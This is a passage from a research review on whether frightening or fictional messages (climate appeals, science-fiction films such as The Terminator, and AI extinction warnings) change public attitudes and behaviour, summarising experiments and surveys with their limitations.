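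The researchers wrote in Scientific American that individual actions may seem futile when people are faced with such enormous stakes. A frightening message can make a problem seem more important and also make one person's contribution seem smaller. Suppose people act when importance × contribution is greater than the cost of acting. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Before the message | After the message | Cost |
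|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a tree | 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 (acts) | 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 (doesn't act) | 1.5 |
| Sharing a post | 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 (doesn't act) | 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 (acts) | 0.6 |

In this example, the message makes planting one tree seem almost pointless, but sharing seems as useful as before, because a problem too big for one person is a reason to tell others.

Participants may have planted fewer trees simply because they ran out of time or patience. The tree task always came last, and the interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time spent on each intervention, five of the 11 appeared to increase tree planting. The frightening message was not among them, and some interventions still appeared to reduce planting. The adjustment isn't conclusive, because participants partly chose how long to spend, and slow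 readers may differ from fast ones in other ways.

A third possibility is that people who had supported a policy or agreed to share a post felt they had done enough. But in every group, people who did more of one thing also tended to do more of the others. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since people who care about the climate would do more of everything anyway.

Donating money takes less time than searching for numbers, so donations are a partial test of whether lack of time keeps people from acting on short messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the only reason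 that short messages change opinions more easily than behaviour that takes time or money.

### Climate fiction

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment on climate fiction, with 1,671 Americans. All of them were "concerned" or "cautious" about global warming, which excluded people who were already alarmed or who dismissed the problem. Some read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future ruined by drought. Others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story set in the present. A comparison group read a story that wasn't about the climate.

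Both climate stories made readers more worried and more likely to think that global warming would harm them personally. The effects were small to medium and, to the researchers' surprise, similar for the two stories. Making one story dystopian apparently added little, which fits the finding that high fear persuades no better than moderate fear.

A month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson argues that novels and repeated exposure should have larger and longer-lasting effects than one short story. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* followed 1,014 people in a randomised trial of an episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*. Gains in climate beliefs and attitudes shrank over time but often lasted seven to ten days.

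Facts can raise support for climate policies more than a story does. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,085 British adults. Some participants read a text adapted from a United Nations climate report, while others read about a day in the life of George, who eats a vegan lunch and signs a petition at work. On a 7-point scale, support for climate policies averaged 4.78 among those who read the facts and 4.45 among those who read about George, the same as in a group that read an unrelated story. The factual text also made people feel much sadder and guiltier, so in this experiment negative emotions accompanied greater support for action.

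People who watched an animated version of George's day, however, gave an average of 47p of their £1 payment to an environmental charity, compared with 39p in the comparison group. The written and audio versions had no such effect. This suggests that video may work better, but the overall difference in donations between formats was not statistically significant. The result also provides little evidence about frightening films, because George's day is cheerful and the video made viewers happier and more hopeful.

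*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* also reviews two smaller American experiments with conflicting results. In one, with 158 people, a personal story about reducing waste led to more recycling and donations than plain information did. In the other, with 438 people, stories about the melting Arctic, including one about Santa Claus and his reindeer, did no better than facts and seemed to weaken intentions to cut emissions.

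Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future. Some letters came from an unnamed person and others from the parent's own future child. Both kinds made parents feel more empathy for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations.

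Fiction might still help by reaching people who avoid the facts. *Approaching Climate Change Through Fiction?* (2025) gives this idea limited support. People who don't tend to avoid threats preferred non-fiction about climate change to fiction, while those who strongly avoid threats had no preference between the two.

Readers also decide for themselves how to respond to a story. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of climate novels. One, a Texas teacher, reconsidered her priorities after reading Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior*, then switched to recyclable shopping bags. Another, a "very liberal" cashier, read Bacigalupi's *The Water Knife*, a thriller about drought that was meant to create sympathy for climate migrants, and became afraid of what people without water might do to him. These anecdotes can't show how common such reactions are, but they show how a story can raise concern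 without leading to useful action.

One remedy is to tell the audience what to do. *The impact of climate content* (Graves, Swords and Morris, 2024), a review for the British film and television industry, found that behaviour changed most when a programme came with further information, resources or a call to action.

### Hope and fear

Many communicators concluded from the arguments against using fear that they should offer hope instead. Rode and Ditto (2021) cite studies in which hopeful people supported climate policies more strongly and campaigned more. But these findings are correlations, and campaigning may make people hopeful.

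In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of a recent slowdown in the growth of carbon emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk and less distressed, and so less motivated to help cut emissions. It didn't make them feel more able to do something about the problem, although supporters of optimistic messages had expected it to.

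A much larger trial, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result. It tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier and less alone. It increased public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters and agreeing to attend marches, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6.

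The two results are compatible because the hopeful messages differed. Hornsey and Fielding told people that the problem was already shrinking, which is a reason to relax, whereas participants in the megastudy were given a reason to join in when they were told that people like them had made a difference. For AI, the equivalent messages might be "researchers are getting these systems under control" and "public pressure has already changed a law".

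Goldwert and colleagues also tested a message that combined frightening predictions with injustice and possible solutions. It did less well than the message that combined efficacy with positive emotion, but the two differed in much more than emotional tone, so the result doesn't prove that fear was the cause. In follow-up experiments, efficacy and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone.

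The rankings changed again when the researchers looked only at observed actions. The message most effective at getting people to write to their representatives presented climate action as patriotic. In the comparison group, 41% wrote a letter, and the published odds ratio of 1.27 implies that the patriotic message raised this to about 47%. An appeal to keep America's natural treasures pure increased donations the most. Short messages can therefore sometimes lead people to give time or money, although Voelkel and colleagues' trial found no such effect on donations. How long the effects lasted is unknown because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

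Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017), in *Reassessing emotion in climate change communication*, think the debate between hope and fear is badly framed. They describe emotions as part of a feedback system that helps people deal with difficult problems, not as "simple levers" that a communicator can pull to get a particular response. On this view, the same fear might lead one person to look for a remedy and another to stop reading, depending on what each already believes. The 63-country trial supports this view, since one frightening message had opposite effects on different outcomes and different people.

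### Climate anxiety

Surveys suggest that people who are more anxious about the climate often do more about it, contrary to what we would expect if fear caused paralysis. In a 32-country study published by Charles Ogunbode and colleagues in 2022, climate anxiety was associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries, more activism in 12, and worse mental wellbeing in 31.

These are correlations too. Activists read a lot about climate change, which could be what makes them anxious. An average can also hide a minority who are too distressed to act. Hannah Ritchie's *Anger, sadness, guilt, hope*, published in Sustainability by Numbers, quotes the psychologist Caroline Hickman's warning that researchers are "nowhere near having a comprehensive understanding" of these emotions. The surveys make it hard to argue that anxiety usually stops people from acting, but they don't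 show that making people more anxious would produce more activists.

### How AI differs from climate change

Climate change is a familiar subject, and average belief in the 63-country trial was already 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for messages to increase it. Opinions about AI catastrophe are newer and probably less settled, so a warning could change them more. In the climate trial, several messages affected belief most among people who were unsure, but these people were also among those whose support for policy fell after the frightening message. If people who are unsure about AI react the same way, a frightening film could make them less willing to support regulation. They may react differently, though, because many people who doubt climate change have heard the case for decades and rejected it, while many who are unsure about AI have hardly thought about it.

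Partisan loyalties could also affect how people respond to warnings. Americans are sharply divided by party on climate change, and in Goldwert and colleagues' trial most interventions had limited effects on Republicans, but in Voelkel and colleagues' trial the effects on attitudes were similar across parties. AI catastrophe is a less partisan issue, so people in both parties may judge warnings about it more fairly.

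Climate change also does visible harm now. In the 63-country trial, making climate change feel close strengthened belief more than any other approach, and a communicator can do that by pointing to a local flood or heatwave. An AI takeover has not happened, so communicators have no footage of one to show. Entertainment may therefore add more to warnings about AI than to warnings about climate change, because people need help imagining a takeover. Real incidents with today's AI systems are harder to dismiss than an invented takeover, though viewers may not see how a chatbot's bad behaviour could lead to human extinction.

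Finally, most people can name something they could do about climate change, such as flying less or eating less beef, but they may settle for something minor, such as recyclable shopping bags. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) found that telling people their carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour. Individuals can take few comparable steps on AI, so a worried viewer has less to settle for but also no obvious place to start. If a sense of futility is what reduced tree planting, it could be a bigger problem for AI, where campaigns have fewer past victories to point to.

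## Whether science fiction shapes attitudes to AI

Most people saw dangerous AI in films before they heard a serious warning about it. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Anyone who warns the public about AI is therefore talking to people who already have an image of it.

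### Complaints about the Terminator

Emilia Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other global risks. Javorsky told Scientific American that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to picture a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real AI systems have no malevolence. This complaint differs from Kelsey Piper's, which is that the films make the danger sound ridiculous. An audience could take the Terminator seriously and still watch for hatred in a machine that is dangerous for some other reason.

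Other critics think the films frighten people without good reason. Much of this argument concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and in 2013 Gregory McNeal accused the campaigners in *Forbes* of using scare tactics. ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, in which he wonders whether anyone would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films.

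If Terminator imagery makes the danger look silly, people who see it with a warning should be less worried than people who get the warning alone. If it frightens people needlessly, they should be more worried, or more hostile to the technology. Javorsky's complaint is harder to test because it is about what people fear, and most studies measure only how much they fear or oppose something.

### Generalising from fictional evidence

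Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that films are a bad place to start thinking about the subject. Storytellers choose events because they are interesting to watch. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, though this may be much more likely than a war that human heroes win. A scriptwriter also has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can express uncertainty by giving several outcomes different probabilities.

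Those details make any particular plot very improbable. Yudkowsky measures this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking one future out of about a million (2^20) equally likely ones takes 20 bits. In the essay's example, the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in capsules, takes 100 bits. Someone with 98 of those bits would still have four candidates left, so almost all the evidence is needed just to justify considering that plot. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* raises the plot without first finding that evidence.

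Under Yudkowsky's rule, a film like The Terminator, in which AI destroys the world, is no reason to expect that outcome or to dismiss a forecast that resembles the film. The essay makes a small exception for novelists who have thought hard about the future. They may have chosen a plot partly because it seemed likely, so their choice deserves a little weight as an opinion.

The essay also makes claims about how films affect viewers, based on observation rather than data. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's nuclear attack, so viewers evidently don't take the film as prophecy. But Yudkowsky thinks many of them reason as though its events had happened on another planet, and then ask whether the same thing will happen here.

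An experiment by Rapp and colleagues (2014) suggests that people draw on outlandish fiction in this way, but less than on realistic fiction. Appel, Krause and colleagues report in *Meaning Through Fiction* that readers used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less than on information from a story with an ordinary setting. The labelling experiments used a realistic murder story, so this is another reason not to apply their results directly to *The Terminator*.

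### What years of viewing might do

According to cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner developed in the 1970s, long exposure to television gradually brings viewers' beliefs about the world closer to what they see on screen. Someone who watches murders on television every evening may come to think that murder is common, even if no single episode persuades them. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres, since a person who mainly watches science fiction sees a different world on screen from one who mainly watches sport.

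The theory predicts that viewers will absorb science fiction's most common message about AI, but it isn't obvious what that message is. HAL 9000 and Skynet try to kill people, while Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films help them. Film scholars think the menacing machines overshadow the friendly ones, but they haven't counted them systematically. In a British survey by Stephen Cave and colleagues, respondents felt more concern than excitement about most of eight common stories about AI.

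David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues instead that even a frightening film can win support for a technology. Showing an invention working for people who need it makes it look possible and desirable. Kirby calls such inventions diegetic prototypes, meaning prototypes that exist inside the story. The 1992 horror film *The Lawnmower Man* created enthusiasm for virtual reality, although its plot is a warning against it. If Kirby is right, a thriller about a superhuman AI could also increase support for building one.

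### "Killer robots"

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether the vocabulary of campaigners against autonomous weapons frightens people. Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines choose targets and reported the results on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Half read dry military wording about weapons, and half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about either a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of respondents opposed them strongly.

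A reader of the blog post pointed out that the label might have the opposite fault and trivialise a serious issue by reminding people of the Terminator. Carpenter replied that the test was meant to check both possibilities and had found neither. But with 500 people in each group, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

Carpenter and Kevin Young then studied the films' influence in a 2018 paper, which they summarise in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science-fiction films and series, several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films freshly in mind when answering those questions.

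Neither the "killer robots" label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen many of the films opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, especially if the film questions came first. The difference between heavy viewers and others could arise because people who dislike military technology enjoy films that portray it badly. This preference explains the effect of question order less well, since Young and Carpenter assigned the order at random. However, the order effect comes from a small group of enthusiasts, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance.

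Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose these weapons because of the weapons themselves, not because of films. When they asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction. This is reasonable evidence against McNeal's charge that the campaign's language creates the fear. But it doesn't answer Scharre's question, because almost everyone in the sample had grown up seeing killer robots on screen. If decades of films had already made armed machines frightening, even the neutral wording would evoke that fear, and people might not know where it came from.

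Other information did change opinion on autonomous weapons. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary. Opposition can therefore change, and a reason to want the weapons seems to have changed it more easily than a scary name did.

### An extinction warning with and without Skynet

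The experiment that best tests the Terminator complaint combined a warning about human extinction with pictures from films. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, followed by one of four texts:

- no further text
- a sentence about social progress, which said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems
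- a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity"
- both sentences

Each person also saw either no images or one of three sets: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking household robots, or menacing film AIs. The last set showed a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

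The film images had no significant effect by themselves. Average support was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence. Only the difference between the two opposing sentences was statistically significant, and it was small (d = 0.17).

Combinations of text and image did matter. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read that AI could end humanity and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw Alexa and Siri. Among people who read the extinction sentence with other images or none, support was about 2.48, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. That is almost the same as among people who read no sentence, so nearly all of the warning's apparent effect came from the group that also saw the film villains.

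The warning worked better beside a picture of the Terminator. If the "silly" complaint were right and the Terminator made people laugh off the danger, the picture should have weakened the warning. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people don't know what to conclude about real AI from a picture of Ultron alone, but that a sentence about the end of humanity gives the picture a meaning, and the picture then reinforces the sentence.

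The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it uses the lowest of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people, and the lowest of many groups is usually low partly by luck. The combined effect of text and image accounted for only about 1% of the differences in opinion. A still picture beside one sentence is a weak imitation of a film. The survey also didn't measure whether people found the warning credible or how worried they were, and a person could find the pairing ridiculous and still oppose AI for other reasons.

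### What science-fiction viewers think of AI

The same survey asked people about their viewing habits, and the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 respondents again about six months later. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, began with an open question about what first came to mind when people thought of AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Only 11% named any science fiction, and 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet. Yudkowsky, by contrast, recalls that more than half of conversations about advanced AI began with a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

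"Robots" may itself come from films, so 11% probably underestimates fiction's influence. Still, people who named a film or series supported AI about as much as those who didn't. The 13% who mentioned a danger, such as surveillance, job losses or machines taking over, supported AI less.

Brewer and colleagues found no overall link in this survey between watching science fiction and supporting AI, although some later research cites the survey as showing that viewers support AI more. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March 2020 nor how that support had changed by the autumn. Links appeared only when the analysis also took account of how closely people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. The table gives the predicted support for AI in the second survey, again from 0 to 4.

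| | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI. Brewer and colleagues think this is because news coverage was mostly positive. Of 114 American news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Such coverage could lead fans to see fiction's helpful robots as realistic and its murderous ones as far-fetched.

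Fans who often talked about technology moved the other way. Menacing machines such as Skynet may give friends more to talk about than helpful ones do. This is a guess, since nobody recorded the conversations. If it is correct, a frightening film could change attitudes more through the conversations it starts than through the viewing, and an experiment that questions people as they leave the screening would miss that effect.

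Both patterns should be interpreted with caution. The survey took account of people's earlier opinions, which makes it better evidence than a single poll, but people still chose their own films, news and friends. The figures in the table are also predictions for the few people at the extremes. Adding all these combinations to the analysis explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in opinion.

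A newer survey found a clearer link between science fiction and support for technology, though it didn't cover AI in general. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults gave their views on two technologies that don't yet exist: mind uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. Frequent viewers of science fiction supported both more than other people did. For mind uploading, each step up a four-point scale of viewing frequency went with 0.31 points more support on a five-point scale, so the most frequent viewers were almost one point more supportive than the least frequent.

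Viewers also rated how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching. More immersed viewers thought both technologies were more likely to arrive, which fits Kirby's idea that films make inventions seem possible. However, people who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored zero for immersion, so the measure partly reflected how often people watched. Following science and technology news was more strongly linked to support than watching science fiction was, and each step up in following the news went with about 0.4 points more support for both technologies. People who are excited about the future probably seek out both science fiction and science news, and a survey taken once can't show whether the excitement or the media habits came first.

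### A whole film about a friendly robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning 56 students to watch one of two little-known feature films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, a service robot looks after an ageing jewel thief who is losing his memory, and they become friends. The comparison film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is also science fiction but has no robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

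Students who had watched *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a humanlike service robot could do, by 1.00 points on a five-point scale. After two weeks the difference was still 0.97. The effect is durable by the standards of research on stories, but it is not surprising, because one item measured whether students could name chores a robot might do for an elderly person, and the film shows a robot doing them.

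Their willingness to buy or use such a robot hardly changed. The difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, with a margin of error of about half a point. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of robots felt robots fitted better with their values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points of extra willingness.

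If that path adds 0.30 points and the total effect is only 0.16, something else must have lowered the total. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot can also put people off, but the experiment is too small to confirm this. Only the choice of film was random, so the second and third steps are correlations. In an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than did those who read a leaflet about it. A story can therefore make a machine seem less threatening than plain information does, at least when the machine is pleasant.

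### Why the results point in different directions

Heavy viewers opposed autonomous weapons but supported mind uploading, and their views on AI in general were no different from other people's. This is partly because some subjects bring a particular film to mind more readily than others. A weapon that chooses its own targets closely resembles the Terminator. "Artificial intelligence" could make fans think of Skynet, Siri or *Star Trek*, and the views of those who think of different examples may cancel out in an average.

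The studies also measured viewing differently. Young and Carpenter counted popular titles, including several with killer robots, while Brewer and colleagues asked how often people watched any science fiction. The second measure doesn't distinguish someone who watches friendly robots from someone who watches murderous ones equally often. *Great Expectations?* used a finer method, asking people which of 16 robot films and series they had seen and how good or bad they thought the main robots were.

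Self-selection can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that technology enthusiasts give AI 3.2 points of support and other people 2.4, and that enthusiasts make up 60% of science-fiction fans but only 20% of non-viewers. If the films lower every fan's support by 0.2 points, fans will still average 2.68 and non-viewers 2.56. A survey would find that fans like AI more, even though the films had lowered their support. The positive link for mind uploading is therefore weak evidence that science fiction wins people over.

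Support for a technology is also a poor measure of how dangerous people think it is. Someone who expects AI to be catastrophic might support public funding for AI research in the hope of making it safe, and someone who thinks the danger is nonsense might oppose AI because of jobs. None of these studies asked people for the probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds a very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

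Kirby's theory concerns the first part. If a film raises the first probability from 40% to 60% and leaves the second at 10%, the viewer's estimate of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6%, even if the viewer also becomes more enthusiastic about the technology. A film could therefore increase both support for AI and belief in the danger, and if a survey measured only support, the results would look favourable to the industry.

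Apart from the 2024 survey, researchers collected all of these data on films and viewers before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had held a conversation with an AI. Appel and colleagues expected people who already know a technology well to learn less about it from science fiction, so films about AI may now have less influence on people's first impressions. More recent experiments have tended to test wording. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests humanlike descriptions of AI systems. A modern version of Bingaman and colleagues' experiment would pair a warning with a scene from a film, and ask people how likely they think the danger is and how much it worries them.

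## Experiments that showed people warnings of AI catastrophe

Experiments on AI warnings are newer and mostly smaller than those on health or climate, but their results don't have to be extrapolated from another subject. Most of them used sober material, such as news headlines, articles and a public lecture, so they are better evidence on whether a warning of AI catastrophe changes people's views at all than on whether an entertaining warning changes them more.

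### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" for this reason. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made the dangers of AGI easy to talk about but didn't make them the greatest risk.

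Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. The first two had 3,000 participants each and the third had 4,800. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so the tone was much the same across topics.

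Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the answers, relative to the comparison group. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

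| Effect of the existential-risk headlines on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for individual answers, this is an effect size (d) of about 0.2, a little below the average for frightening messages. The third study asked the question on a ten-point scale, and the gain of 0.31 points was not significant after the adjustment. Overall, the effect is probably real but modest.

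Ratings of present harms did not fall consistently. The result closest to supporting the distraction hypothesis was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance. A drop would make sense, because a biased hiring program may seem minor compared with the end of humanity. But Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, found a slight rise. A rough average of the two, calculated from the published p-values, is a fall of about 0.15 points with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small distraction effect is still possible.

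Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and adjusting for that many tests makes any single effect harder to establish. The adjustment reduces the risk of claiming an effect that doesn't exist, but it also makes it easier to conclude that an effect is absent.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as changes in concern, but they asked participants about capability, likelihood and impact, which are not the same as worry. The title of the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* has the same problem. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but that doesn't show which they found more alarming. Oddly, they expected both to have about the same impact if they occurred. Anyone who took extinction literally would presumably have given it the top score, so many participants may have had something milder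 in mind.

Separate ratings are also a weak test of whether one risk distracts people from another, because people can rate any number of problems highly but have limited attention. Someone could rate extinction and deepfakes 9 out of 10 each but have time to write to a representative about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article itself gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact. It therefore doesn't show whether the headlines led to action.

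Many critics are more worried about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which individuals lose interest in present harms, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. For example, a minister could be well aware of biased algorithms and still spend the year's budget on preventing an AI takeover.

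*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the institutional version of the argument as the claim that talk of extinction has effects such as hype and investment, which draw effort away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt and also need evidence. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction, and extra investment doesn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with bias. Some distraction could still occur, according to the paper, if a warning is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. Films about AI takeover usually concern future systems, but few explicitly play down current harms such as deepfakes.

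### What longer texts change

People read a headline in seconds, so its small effect may not predict the effect of longer warnings. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a test of longer warnings, in which 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet between January and May 2026. The packet contained excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

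The researchers used a Bayes factor to measure the evidence that views had changed. It is how many times more probable the results are if views changed than if they didn't. After reading the packet, participants saw AI's effect on society less favourably (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and had less confidence in safety testing (37). Their views on the responsibility of users and developers for harm, and on AI replacing human workers, changed little or not at all. The result for loss of human control, the topic closest to existential risk, was inconclusive.

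The questionnaire may explain why, because the researchers avoided repetition by using different statements about loss of control before and after the reading. Someone might agree that people may be unable to turn off an advanced AI but reject a differently worded statement about loss of control. Such differences in wording can hide a real change or create a false one. The safety-testing questions also differed, so if the second set described harder tasks, confidence would have fallen even if nobody had read the packet. The question about society was identical both times, which makes that result more reliable.

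Another 718 people, who would have made a useful comparison group, answered the same questions before and after reading neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. But the researchers judged the Doomsday packet only by whether its readers' answers changed, without testing whether they changed more than the other group's.

They used the 718 participants to test humanlike wording. Some read, for example, that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. For 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings, and the "killer robots" label had likewise made little difference. Readers of the Doomsday packet also described a chatbot in slightly more humanlike terms afterwards, although the Bayes factor was only 2.7. If the finding holds up, even a sober warning may encourage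 people to picture a humanlike machine, an image Emilia Javorsky blames on films.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna Roniger reports an experiment from a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a comparison group or to one of three articles explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

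The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among the fear article's readers, 9% rated existential risk as extremely high, versus 2% of the comparison group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the comparison group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect but did not eliminate it.

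All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hope article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, as did people who thought regulation would work, and the hope article was better at persuading them that it would. This fits the fear-appeal research, in which threat and response efficacy both help. It also suggests that a warning about AI can offer people a remedy they believe in, even though it is hard to promise that one letter will make a difference.

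Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest after the fear article, and people who felt hopeful supported a pause less. That resembles Hornsey and Fielding's finding that good news about carbon emissions made people less motivated to cut them. The fear and hope articles also slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and to talk about them, but Roniger didn't observe whether people did either.

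The study's main weakness is that it used only one article for each tone. The hope and fear articles differed in their facts and credibility as well as their mood, so emotion may not account for all the differences in response. Roniger measured fear, hope and belief in regulation as reactions, so their links with policy support are correlations. Roniger says the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses and advises against drawing firm recommendations from it alone.

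### Before and after a video, an article or a talk

Earlier studies of AI warnings had no comparison group. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Georgiadis (2023) surveyed ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands before and after they read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed three events that could cause extinction. On average, 40% added AI to the list or moved it higher, though this ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video.

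This second measure makes the items look more effective than they were, because it counts upward changes and treats downward ones as no effect. If 10 people in a group of 50 moved AI up the list at random and 10 moved it down, the group would not have changed overall, but the item would score 20%. The average estimate includes changes in both directions, but it could still have risen partly because participants answered the same question twice within minutes.

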